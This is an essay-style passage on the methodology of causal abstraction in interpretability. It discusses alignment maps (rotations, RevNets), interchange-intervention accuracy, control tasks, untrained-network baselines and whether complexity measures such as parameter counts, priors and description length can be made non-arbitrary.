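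The researchers knew which algorithm they had trained into each network, but they could not have identified it from a RevNet's score on held-out interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard could reply that both networks implement both algorithms. To decide which algorithm explains more, we would need a test further from the training data, as the change of names was.

### Control tasks

We can also check whether a map succeeds at something the network gives it no reason to succeed at. The control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) do this for probes, by giving each word a random part of speech to memorise. Hewitt and Liang measure the result by

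selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
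| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Its small advantage on the real task could therefore come from being better at memorising. Dropout didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probes.

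A parameter count would also separate the probe with ten hidden units from the one with 1,000, but control accuracy depends on the training data as well. Hewitt and Liang found that training a probe of the same size on fewer sentences can raise selectivity for parts of speech, because real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. Voita and Titov's online codes also use this difference in how many examples are needed.

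Control accuracy also depends on the layer. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). The probe has the same number of parameters on both layers, so a penalty on parameter count would still rank the first layer higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier from the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. Subtracting control accuracy therefore adjusts for how much a particular probe can memorise from a particular layer with a given amount of training.

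### Controls for interventions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, applied control tasks to interventions. They tested Pythia models on 29 tasks, most of them about English grammar. In one, the base begins "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source begins "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The intervention moves the base's hidden state along a single direction until its position on that direction matches the source's. Its strength is

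log [ (p(is) / p(are) before) × (p(are) / p(is) after) ]

which is zero if the intervention has no effect. If the model gives "is" 90% and "are" 10% before the intervention, and the reverse afterwards, the score is log(9 × 9), or about 4.4.

Arora and colleagues used 400 training examples and 100 separate test examples for each task. They took each method's score at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged over layers. They also tested how well each method could produce an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs, and adjusted its score for this. Each table cell lists the raw effect, followed by the adjusted score, or selectivity.

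| Pythia model | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 / 1.84 | 1.16 / 1.38 | 1.04 / 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 / 2.87 | 2.70 / 2.86 | 2.12 / 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 / 2.93 | 3.13 / 3.27 | 2.23 / 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 | 3.17 / 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 | 2.91 / 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest raw effect, but with the control, the linear probe has higher selectivity than DAS in all six models with 160 million parameters or more. Arora and colleagues still conclude that DAS outperforms the other methods, and they describe the control as narrowing its lead.

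All three methods produce one direction in the same space, so a parameter count would penalise them equally, but they choose that direction differently. The linear probe and the difference in means look for a direction that separates singular from plural inputs. DAS looks for whichever direction makes the model produce the required output, which also helps it when that output is arbitrary. The control therefore detects flexibility that comes from the training objective, even within the linear family, which researchers usually exempt from any penalty.

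### Choosing a control

Designing a control task also involves choices. Pimentel and co-authors object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that random tags make the task unnaturally simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag in every sentence. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words. This control would not reveal a probe that is bad at memorising but can still work out grammar for itself.

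In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity conflicted with other evidence. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes, but an earlier test in the same study had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random labels. A network that makes words easy to tell apart also makes their random tags easier to learn.

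The choice of control also determines what we subtract. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control assigns the same random label to every state at a position, which tests how much the probe uses information other than position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against this second control was positive for all 50 probes in the main results, but it measures only whether a probe can tell successes from failures at the same position.

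### Finding the inputs where a map works

A map may generalise to some inputs and fail on others, and a single IIA score doesn't show which. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an abstraction holds. They keep only inputs the network answers correctly, and link two of them if swaps in both directions give the outputs the algorithm predicts. They then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to assign new inputs to a bucket.

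In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements about people filling containers with drinks, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The well-explained bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. When a classifier used position alone to select unseen inputs, IIA was 90%, compared with 98% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components, with only a few active at once.

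The result on unseen inputs supports the case for testing prediction. The high agreement inside the original bucket adds no support, because the search required that agreement. Without the test on new inputs, we could improve almost any map's score by discarding the cases where it fails.

High agreement within a bucket can also mean very little. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to look for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from its country and other attributes. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the answer, so an intervention that did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent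 language in general.

Their bucketing method supports the generalisation view only in part. The new inputs in the Gemma experiment come from the same distribution as the old ones, and researchers must specify the task and the algorithm in advance. The method can therefore show where an abstraction holds within a task, but not which new inputs a good explanation should cover.

### Which shift should count?

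The choice of test can decide the result, just as the choice of λ can. The untrained Pythia model passed a test with new sentences and failed one with new names, so a researcher who ran only the first would have reported near-perfect generalisation. Tests could also vary many other things, such as sentence structure or language, and most maps will probably fail if the test data differ enough from the training data.

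We can use the algorithm to choose what kind of change to test, but not how large it should be. The variable for ABAB or ABBA depends on the order of the names, not on which names they are, so the claim that a network implements this algorithm implies that the map should work for new names. By the same reasoning, the map for hierarchical equality should work for new objects. Unusual names may be a fair test, but names the model cannot process are not.

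A map's failure on new inputs can also have several causes. If the network gets those inputs wrong, we learn little about the map from a low IIA, which is one reason to keep only correctly answered inputs, as Li and colleagues do. But the network could answer the new inputs correctly by a different method, and the map would then fail on them even if it were right about the original ones.

Successful generalisation is ambiguous too, because a flexible map could learn a general rule for comparing objects and apply it to whatever information the network preserves. This would explain why a RevNet scored above 80% on hierarchical equality with new objects, even though the network was untrained. Generalisation is evidence against memorisation, but it can't rule out a map that computes the algorithm's variables itself. Limiting the map's complexity makes that computation harder, so complexity is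 more than a proxy for generalisation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard would probably accept that the test depends on our purposes, since they think good explanations always do. People may therefore disagree about which test set to use, but they can argue about it by asking what the explanation is for. If a researcher claims that a model tracks the order of names, we can ask for a test with new names. If the claim covers only a fixed list, the original test may be enough. We can't work out from the claim in a similar way how many points of IIA to deduct for a thousand parameters. Researchers can still choose a convenient test after seeing the results, so they should decide which changes to test before they train the map.

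## Whether measured curves separate trained networks from random ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing about its task, so it is a good control for an accuracy-complexity curve. If it gives the same curve as a trained network of the same design, the curve is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues made this comparison with small perceptrons and language models. They plot most of their IIA results and give numbers for only some.

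### Three layers of a trained perceptron

They trained their perceptron for hierarchical equality on about a million examples, until its accuracy exceeded 99%. They then fitted the identity map, a rotation and a ten-layer RevNet to each of the three candidate algorithms at each of the perceptron's three hidden layers. They repeated each fit ten times and plotted the best run and the mean.

The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA for the two algorithms that store an equality fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found in 2023. With the RevNet, IIA for these two algorithms was almost perfect at every depth. IIA for the identity-of-first-argument algorithm stayed near 50% with all three maps.

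The fall in the third layer looks like evidence that the network no longer stores the two equalities separately. But the design of the network also predicts it. As Sutter and colleagues define the perceptron, only a weighted sum lies between the third hidden layer and the scores for True and False. Suppose a linear map swaps L from a source into a base. The new hidden state is one part computed from the source plus another computed from the base, so the lead of True over False is also a sum:

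lead = a(source) + b(base)

The algorithm with both equalities requires this lead to be positive when L in the source equals R in the base, and negative otherwise. Take one source with L true and one with L false, and one base with R true and one with R false. The four swaps must then satisfy

a(L true) + b(R true) > 0

a(L false) + b(R false) > 0

a(L true) + b(R false) < 0

a(L false) + b(R true) < 0

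The first two lines sum to a positive number and the last two to a negative one, but both sums contain the same four terms, so at least one swap in every four must fail. If each equality holds half the time, no linear map at this layer can score more than 75%, even if the network stores L perfectly in a dedicated subspace.

The RevNet's near-perfect score there therefore doesn't show that the network goes on to compare two stored equalities. A weighted sum cannot compare L with R, so φ⁻¹ must combine them. The network may already have made the comparison by the third layer, in which case the RevNet only moves the hidden state to where the network would have put it. But then the network would resemble Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit with the unused variable, where the map computed the right equality from the left one and the final answer.

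The distances between hidden states also suggest that the third layer is organised around the answer. The table gives the smallest distance Sutter and colleagues found between two inputs of each kind, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Layer | Inputs with different answers | Inputs that differ on L, R or both |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| First | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Second | 0.032 | 0.012 |
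| Third | 0.089 | 0.015 |

The right-hand column includes pairs that differ on both equalities and so have the same answer. In the third layer, the closest pairs in that column must usually be of this kind, because inputs with different answers are about six times as far apart. In the first layer the ratio is only about two. These nearest-neighbour distances vary a lot from seed to seed, so they are weak evidence of how the states are typically arranged.

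### Untrained perceptrons

The size of the map affects IIA even on the trained network. With one-layer RevNets, mean IIA over five runs rose with the width of F and G and with the size of the swapped block. The same pattern held for the left-equality algorithm.

They fitted maps to the perceptron as it trained for two passes through its data, using a block of eight and keeping the best of five runs. Before training, the most complex map already scored over 80% in the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Simpler maps scored lower at first and gradually caught up as the network learned. The trained and untrained curves therefore differ most for simple maps. For the most complex map, the gap is less than 20 points, and a larger RevNet might close it.

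Untrained networks were easier to align at later layers, probably because less of the network comes after them. At the third layer, the map only has to move the hidden state in the direction that raises the right score. At the first layer, the change must still have that effect after passing through two more layers of random weights.

The most encouraging result for curves comes from the identity-of-first-argument algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found some alignment with it during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, but this faded in the second half. Over the same period, the algorithm with both equalities became easier to align. If this reflects which maps exist and not just which ones training found, learning lowered the capacity needed for the both-equalities algorithm and raised it for the identity-of-first-argument algorithm. An untrained network alone couldn't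 show this, since a general improvement in how well maps fit would help both algorithms.

The task with six objects is harder to interpret. Untrained networks often exceeded 80% here too. In ordinarily trained networks, whose algorithm is unknown, And-Or scored higher under rotations, and linear IIA for And-Or-And approached 50% in the later layers. One-layer RevNets reversed this ranking. With F and G only four units wide, they were almost perfect for And-Or-And, but at the second layer And-Or never reached a perfect score at any width. Ten-layer RevNets were almost perfect for both algorithms everywhere. So the two algorithms' curves seem to cross and then meet as the maps become more complex.

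During training, linear IIA for And-Or-And in the last two layers first rose and then fell, while IIA with RevNets stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have begun with a linear encoding and later replaced it with a non-linear one. Another possible explanation is that the network stopped encoding the variables, since a RevNet that can align an untrained network can presumably also align a trained one that no longer encodes them.

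### Pythia and the order of two names

The larger experiment uses indirect object identification and four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The algorithm is again the one that stores only whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA.

Suppose the base is the ABBA sentence in which Kristi gives the mango to Juana, and the source is an ABAB sentence about two other people. Swapping the variable should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". The source's names should have no effect, because the algorithm uses only the source's pattern. Sutter and colleagues count only the first tokens of the base's two names as possible outputs, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

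The interventions swapped half of the latent variables at the middle layer of each model. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a RevNet aligned the algorithm with models of every size. IIA was perfect for all four models with random weights, but after full training it was lower for the two smallest.

The researchers suggest that small models saturate late in training. Their hidden states then point in nearly the same direction, which makes it harder for a RevNet to extract the information it needs. If so, a lower score reflects how accessible the information is and has little to do with whether the model uses the algorithm.

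For the 410M model, they also varied the RevNet's depth and tracked IIA through training. The model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Roughly follows the model's accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect later in training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | High for much of training, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
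| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including before training |

Each checkpoint's column in the table gives a rough accuracy-complexity curve. Training lowers the capacity needed for a perfect score, from a deep RevNet before training to a single reversible layer by the end. The eight-layer map's score hardly changes over the same period, so we couldn't use it to tell whether the model had been trained.

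The four-layer map, however, did worse at step 1,000 than at the start. Sutter and colleagues think the model may have been relying on word frequencies at that point and mostly ignoring the context, so changes to its hidden state had less influence on the answer. The eight-layer map still succeeded. The capacity needed may therefore have risen before it fell, in which case needing a lower-capacity map does not always mean that the model has learned more.

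The 410M model has 1,024 dimensions, so a rotation has about 524,000 free parameters. A reversible layer has about 132,000 if F and G each have one hidden layer of 64 units, the width used here. By parameter count, the RevNets with one and two layers are therefore simpler than the rotation, and the one with four is about equal to it. In the fully trained model, the one-layer RevNet would then be both simpler and more accurate than the rotation, so the rotation would no longer be on the Pareto frontier.

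### What the left-hand end can tell us

Linear IIA follows the model's accuracy more closely than RevNet IIA does, so Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they cannot justify it formally. Their intuition is reasonable, because if the score stays low until the model can do the task, we at least avoid attributing an algorithm to random weights.

But if we choose a map family because its IIA follows accuracy, we need another reason to think IIA measures something accuracy doesn't. We already know an untrained model can't do the task. Causal abstraction is meant to identify which of several algorithms a successful model uses, and a comparison with random weights doesn't test whether it can.

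Another problem with the linear scores is that they were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take to mean that a linear map may also learn the task. This is possible because the model is sure to repeat its own mistakes only when the base and source are the same input. With two different inputs, the swap usually produces a new mixture of latent variables, and training can choose a φ that sends this mixture to a hidden state with the right answer, even when the base and source share a pattern and the swap should change nothing.

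Suppose a share s of the test interventions use the same input as base and source. Then

IIA = (1 − s) × IIA on different inputs + s × ordinary accuracy

An untrained model with 50% accuracy that scores perfectly on different inputs gets a total of 100% if s is zero and 95% if s is 10%. Raising s reduces the problem without removing it. Reporting ordinary accuracy beside IIA is simpler. If IIA is clearly higher, the map is probably supplying part of the answer, and we can see this without measuring the map's complexity. This check would flag the perfect scores on untrained models and on the small models that never learn the task, but not a wrong algorithm attributed to a network that is always right.

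The best evidence for that case comes from the networks trained to follow And-Or or And-Or-And. Linear maps left the wrong algorithm 25 to 35 points behind the right one, while RevNets removed almost all of the gap. The simple end of the curve gives information here that the networks' accuracy does not, since all of them were over 99.9% accurate. But the training may have favoured this result, because it forced each variable into its own group of neurons in the second layer, where both the identity map and rotations can find it. A network that learned the same algorithm without this constraint might store its variables in a form that is harder for these maps to find.

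The RevNets that Sutter and colleagues used on these networks all had ten layers, so we have only the two ends of the curve. RevNets with one, two or four layers would show how much capacity it takes to make the wrong algorithm fit. If the right algorithm consistently needed less, even in networks trained to encode it non-linearly, researchers would have a much better reason to trust the curve's shape on networks whose algorithm is unknown.

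### Low scores that come from failed training

Training can miss a map that works, so a measured curve is only a lower bound on the best possible score, for untrained networks as well as trained ones. Suppose rotations score 95% on a trained network and 60% on a random one. The true best scores could be anywhere from 95% to 100% for the trained network and from 60% to 100% for the random one. Although the measured gap is 35 points, the true gap could be 40 points, or the trained network could have no advantage.

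Gradient descent sometimes found a map only late in the run. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. The full run was about 7,800 steps, or two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256. If Sutter and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, they would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that networks with random weights are hard to align.

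The same problem could affect the identity-of-first-argument algorithm. The researchers attribute its low score to a lack of capacity, but stopping training during a long plateau would give a similar score. In the perceptron experiments, they stopped training after five passes without enough improvement, which is 1,000 steps at their batch size. The plateau in the 31M model lasted about twice as long. The loss may behave differently on the two tasks, but training the same RevNet for longer would test the capacity explanation and take little compute.

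The researchers changed the training settings for the two smaller Pythia models, using 64-bit arithmetic and a learning rate ten times higher. They describe both changes as crucial for convergence. When a small trained model scores below its untrained copy, poor optimisation is therefore a possible cause, as is saturation.

They also repeated the main experiment on five versions of the 410M model trained from different random seeds. Using a RevNet as the map, they could align most of them perfectly with the algorithm. The fourth never learned the task. The third learned it, but they could not align it even with a complex map. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model that solves the task lacks the algorithm, while a model with random weights has it. They think they probably just trained the map badly, since they had too little computing power to tune its settings thoroughly.

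How repeated runs are summarised also matters. The perceptron plots show the best run in most comparisons but the mean when comparing RevNet widths, so heights in the two kinds of plot are not directly comparable. If a random network has a high best score and a low mean, suitable maps exist but are hard to find. Researchers who run DAS once would probably miss them and judge the control too favourably.

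We can catch failed training by starting each larger map from the best smaller one. With nested families, we can add a reversible layer in which F and G output zero to the trained rotation, so that the loss starts where the smaller map's ended. If the loss on the training interventions ends higher than it started, the optimiser has failed. This prevents false dips, but a map can still get stuck near its starting point, so some runs should start from random settings.

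*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a causal-variable track whose entrants had to submit a trained map and a trained inverse. One entry extended DAS with a multi-layer perceptron, and another used a less expressive orthogonal version. If a learned inverse is only approximate, passing a hidden state through the map and back can change the network's answer even when nothing is swapped. To show how much of a score comes from the map, one would then need to test an untrained copy of the network both with and without swaps.

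## Whether a complexity measure can avoid being arbitrary

In the largest Pythia model, the one-layer RevNet was more accurate than the rotation and had fewer parameters, so by parameter count it was the simpler map. But there are several ways to count a map's parameters, and the choice between them can change which map counts as simpler.

### Three counts for one swap

Suppose an algorithm has a single variable, and we look for it in one dimension of a layer with 1,024 activations, the width of that Pythia model. (The counts below are an original calculation, not a published result.) A rotation is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W, so storing it takes 1,048,576 numbers. Its rows must have length one and be perpendicular to one another, which leaves 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 free parameters.

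Most of those parameters have no effect on the swap. With one swapped coordinate, the matrix W⁻¹PW in the formula for a linear swap is the product of a column u of W⁻¹ and a row vᵀ of W:

h′ = h_base + u vᵀ(h_source − h_base), with vᵀu = 1

The map reads the variable along v and writes it along u, and vᵀu = 1 because W times its inverse is the identity matrix. If W is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so u and v are the same unit vector. That vector has 1,024 entries, and fixing its length leaves 1,023 free. The rotation's other 522,753 parameters only rotate the unswapped coordinates among themselves.

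If W only has to be invertible, u and v can differ, and together they have 2,048 entries. The condition vᵀu = 1 removes one degree of freedom. The freedom to rescale removes another, because doubling u and halving v leaves the swap unchanged, so 2,046 remain.

| Map | Stored numbers | Free parameters | Numbers that affect the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1,048,576 | 523,776 | 1,023 |
| Invertible linear map | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,046 |
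| One-layer RevNet | about 132,000 | about 132,000 | about 98,000 or more |

The RevNet here has 64 hidden units in each of F and G, as in the Pythia experiment. Some of its parameters also don't affect the swap, such as the constants that F and G add to their outputs, but most do. It is the simplest of the three maps if we count stored numbers or free parameters, and by far the most complex if we count only the parameters that affect the swap.

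In the experiment itself, the one-layer RevNet remains simpler than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the latent variables, so a rotation needs 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers even by the smallest count. If they had swapped only a small block, the rotation would be simpler by that count.

I think the smallest count has the best justification, because two maps that make identical swaps get the same IIA and no interchange intervention can distinguish them. At 8 bits per number, the description length of the same one-dimensional swap is either 8,184 bits or about 8.4 million bits, depending on the count.

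The argument extends to non-linear maps. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on a given set of blocks if and only if it re-expresses each block separately, in any invertible way, and then possibly reorders the coordinates. We also have to keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. So we could follow φ with an invertible million-parameter network that acts only inside the block for R, and every swap would give the same result. A fair count would use the smallest map that makes the same swaps, but that map is hard to find for a RevNet.

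### Priors and programming languages

Alice and Bob can agree on an efficient code that wastes no bits on redundant parameters, so a description length seems to avoid this problem. But the code depends on their prior, and Pimentel and colleagues warn that one can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes.

Alice and Bob can easily do the same with alignment maps. Suppose they give one particular ten-layer RevNet a prior probability of one half. Sending it then takes 1 bit instead of the 44,800 needed to list its parameters, and every other map takes only 1 bit more than before. They can't do this for many maps at once, because the probabilities must sum to one, so it helps to fix the prior before anyone examines the network. Even then, the prior expresses a belief about which maps are likely. For example, a prior that favours straight directions turns the linear representation hypothesis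 from a strict limit into a preference, so other maps are allowed but take more bits to send.

Priors that look alike can also rank matrices differently. To show that their nuclear-norm penalty fits into the MDL framework, Pimentel and colleagues use a prior based on the square of the nuclear norm and wrongly equate it with an ordinary bell curve over the entries of the matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so if those are 3 and 4, its square is 49. The bell curve depends on the sum of their squares, which is 25. A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5 scores 25 on both, so it is simpler than the first matrix under the nuclear-norm prior but equally complex under the bell curve.

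Gauderis and colleagues choose their prior openly. They describe the structural part of their description length as objective, but define it as −log₂ of the probability that the researcher assigns to each decomposition of the network. They recommend giving high probability to decompositions that we expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If that ranking matches how hard the decompositions are to interpret, shortening the structural description always gives a better explanation overall. This guarantee depends on the match, and checking the match requires a measure of interpretability, which the description length was meant to provide. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a researcher who doesn't believe the ranking matches can instead hope that it does, using a code that merely becomes less efficient if it doesn't.

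We could try to do without a prior by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the map. We would then have to choose a programming language instead, but a classic theorem limits how much that choice matters. Any program in language A can run in language B if we put an interpreter for A in front of it, so moving to B adds at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every map.

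The added constant hardly matters for very long programs, but the programs for alignment maps may not be long enough. Suppose the shortest programs for two maps are 8,000 and 40,000 bits long in one language. If the constant is 16,000 bits (2 kilobytes) in either direction, another language could make the two lengths equal, and a slightly larger constant could reverse their order. Real interpreters are usually longer than that. A language with a built-in command for rotations shortens the programs for linear maps, and one with a built-in command for reversible layers does the same for RevNets.

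### Which coordinates count as simple

The identity map has no parameters only because we describe hidden states by their neurons. Sutter and colleagues list three hypotheses about how networks store information: in separate groups of neurons, in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary non-linear ones. They note that the evidence that neurons are special is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. But Andrej Karpathy found a meaningful neuron in a language model as early as 2015.

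In some layers, the neurons do have a special role. If the network replaces each neuron's negative values with zero, rotating the layer first would change the network's behaviour. But if the steps on either side of a layer are all linear, we can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the function the network computes. A variable that had a neuron to itself may then need a rotation to recover it, so its free parameter count could rise from zero to 523,776.

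Rotating the layer doesn't affect the family of all rotations, because a rotation followed by another rotation is still a rotation, but stretching or slanting the layer does. Suppose two neurons hold L + R and R. To change R alone, the map has to read along (0, 1), where only R appears, and write along (1, 1), since both neurons depend on R. A rotation can't do this because it reads and writes along the same vector, but an invertible linear map can.

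If we allow a larger family of alignment maps, more changes of format make no difference to the result. If we allow all invertible maps, no such change matters, but by Sutter and colleagues' theorem we also can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the task. So we can't just require a complexity measure to give the same answer in all coordinates, and someone has to decide which changes of coordinates are harmless.

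### Choices that a charge on the map leaves out

A complexity penalty on φ also leaves out several decisions that affect the result. The choice of one layer out of 32 takes only 5 bits to report, but it gives the researcher 32 chances to find a good fit. Even the list of layers is partly a convention. Gauderis and colleagues call depth an implementation choice, because we can often flatten several layers into one or spread one layer over several.

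The formal definition of causal abstraction also includes a function that converts the numbers in each block into the value of a variable in the algorithm. DAS never trains this function. For the map in the theorem's proof, computing the value of R from a block requires a lookup, which a complexity penalty on φ alone would not count.

The algorithm is the largest choice that a penalty on map complexity leaves out. An algorithm can store the entire input in one internal variable and compute the answer from it in the last step. The identity map, which has no parameters, can then align the whole layer with that variable. Every swap replaces the base's hidden state with the source's, so the network gives the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. If the network always solves the task, IIA is 100%. A penalty on maps alone would therefore rank this empty explanation above every useful one.

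We could also charge for the algorithm's length, but that length depends on which steps we treat as basic. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat an interpretation as relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and say that ignoring that level leads to pathological definitions of when two interpretations are the same. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. In a language with a sorting command, the four sorting algorithms would be short and nearly identical.

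Their own method makes variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then tests whether the network's hidden states are as similar to its own variants' as to another network's. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method doesn't require writing the algorithm down or measuring its complexity, but its similarity measure depends only on how well one set of hidden states can be linearly transformed into another. Two networks that use the same algorithm could therefore look different if their formats are related non-linearly.

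### A network with a scrambler

We can make the problem of format precise with a thought experiment. Take a layer with two neurons that hold a and b, where a stores L and b stores R. Insert a fixed invertible function S after this layer, and insert its inverse S⁻¹ before the next layer. The two cancel, so the network gives the same output as before on every input. For S, use the reversible layer from the earlier example, in which F and G both square their input:

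a′ = a + b²

b′ = b + (a′)²

Before the change, we could swap R by replacing b. With the base (1, −2) and the source (4, 3), this gives (1, 3). After the change, the base's state is (5, 23) and we need to reach (10, 103), so the intervention must add (5, 80). If the base is (2, −2) instead, the intervention must turn (6, 34) into (11, 124), which means adding (5, 90). These two changes point in different directions, but a one-dimensional linear swap always moves the state along the same direction u, so no linear map can swap R correctly in both cases.

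A non-linear map can still align the scrambled layer. If φ was right for the original layer, then undoing S and then applying φ is right for the scrambled one, with exactly the same IIA. If S is a ten-layer RevNet on 16 neurons and φ is a rotation, the map's parameter count rises from 120 to 5,720.

The added penalty reflects the format. The algorithm and the network's answers are the same, and each swap has the same effect as its counterpart did before. Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on the researcher's goal. Someone who wants to monitor R during use, or to change it, has to unscramble the layer, and the extra complexity is a fair estimate of the extra work. But for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, the penalty would count against the correct answer for an irrelevant reason.

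Comparisons between algorithms on the same layer are affected less. If each algorithm's best map must also first undo S, all the description lengths rise by about the same amount and their order stays the same. Between two networks, or two layers of one network, the increases may differ and change the order. A strict linear limit works badly for both kinds of comparison because it may make every algorithm appear absent.

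One could object that the scrambled layer really is organised differently. Zaghw and colleagues give the smallest example of this, with two binary variables x1 and x2 that become

y1 = x1 xor x2, and y2 = x2

where xor is 1 if its two inputs differ. To set x1 to 0 in the new coordinates, we have to copy y2 into y1, so the intervention depends on the current state. No single coordinate corresponds to x1 any more. The algorithm still fits if we allow copying as a basic intervention, but not if every intervention must set a group of coordinates to fixed values. Their theorem does not condemn all mixing between blocks, since a particular abstraction can survive a change that would break others.

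Parameter counts don't reflect one difference between the scrambled network's alignment map and the theorem's artificial one. Most of the complexity in the scrambled network's map comes from copying S⁻¹, which the network itself computes on every input. In the proof, nothing in the network corresponds to the table inside φ. A good complexity measure would penalize the table but not the copy of S⁻¹.

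### Measuring what a map can memorise or learn

Several measures test what the map can do instead of counting its parameters. Pimentel and colleagues train a probe on randomly shuffled labels and use its accuracy on that training data as its complexity. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of the same word can get different labels, so memorising one label per word doesn't help. In a stricter version, they also shuffle the words, because a probe could otherwise use the structure of real sentences to tell its training examples apart.

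For alignment maps, we would shuffle the algorithm's answers among the interventions, train a map to produce the shuffled answers, and record its training IIA. The researcher does not have to specify a prior and can compare rotations with RevNets directly. A rotation's 522,753 redundant parameters don't count towards its complexity, because they have no effect on the swap and so can't help the map memorise answers.

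The result still depends on how much there is to memorise. Sutter and colleagues' ten-layer RevNet could memorise the identity-of-first-argument algorithm's answers to 1,000 interventions but not to 1,280,000. Those answers were not random, but the finding suggests that the same RevNet's capacity to memorise would seem almost unlimited on a small set and almost nil on a large one.

The measure also applies to the whole family of maps, so the identity and the most elaborate rotation get the same complexity score if both came from a search over all rotations. Pimentel and colleagues distinguish the complexity of a family from the complexity of one trained model, and what a family can represent from what training tends to find. Established measures from learning theory also differ in which inputs they use. Rademacher complexity tests a family on real inputs, whereas the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension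 uses the inputs that are easiest for the family to label arbitrarily. Hidden states that are close together are harder to label separately, so the two measures could rank maps differently.

The surplus description length of Whitney and colleagues measures learning instead of memorising. Their experiment with three representations of handwritten digits shows its advantage over an ordinary online code. With 60 training examples, a compressed code from an autoencoder had the lowest loss and the shortest description length. With 31,936, features from a network trained on photographs were best on both, and the autoencoder's code had the highest loss. For a tolerance of 0.1, the new measures gave only lower bounds on the small dataset, correctly indicating that it was too early to choose a representation. On the large dataset, the photograph features needed 3,395 examples to reach that tolerance,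 the raw pixels needed 31,936, and the autoencoder's code needed more than were available.

Besides the tolerance, researchers have to choose a learning procedure. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's architecture and training settings affect the result, and recommend that the field agree on a standard procedure. For alignment maps, the starting point alone could matter. Training that begins at the identity will almost immediately find a variable that has its own neuron, which again favors the neuron basis. A scrambler can also be very hard to learn from examples, even though anyone could copy its inverse from the network's weights.

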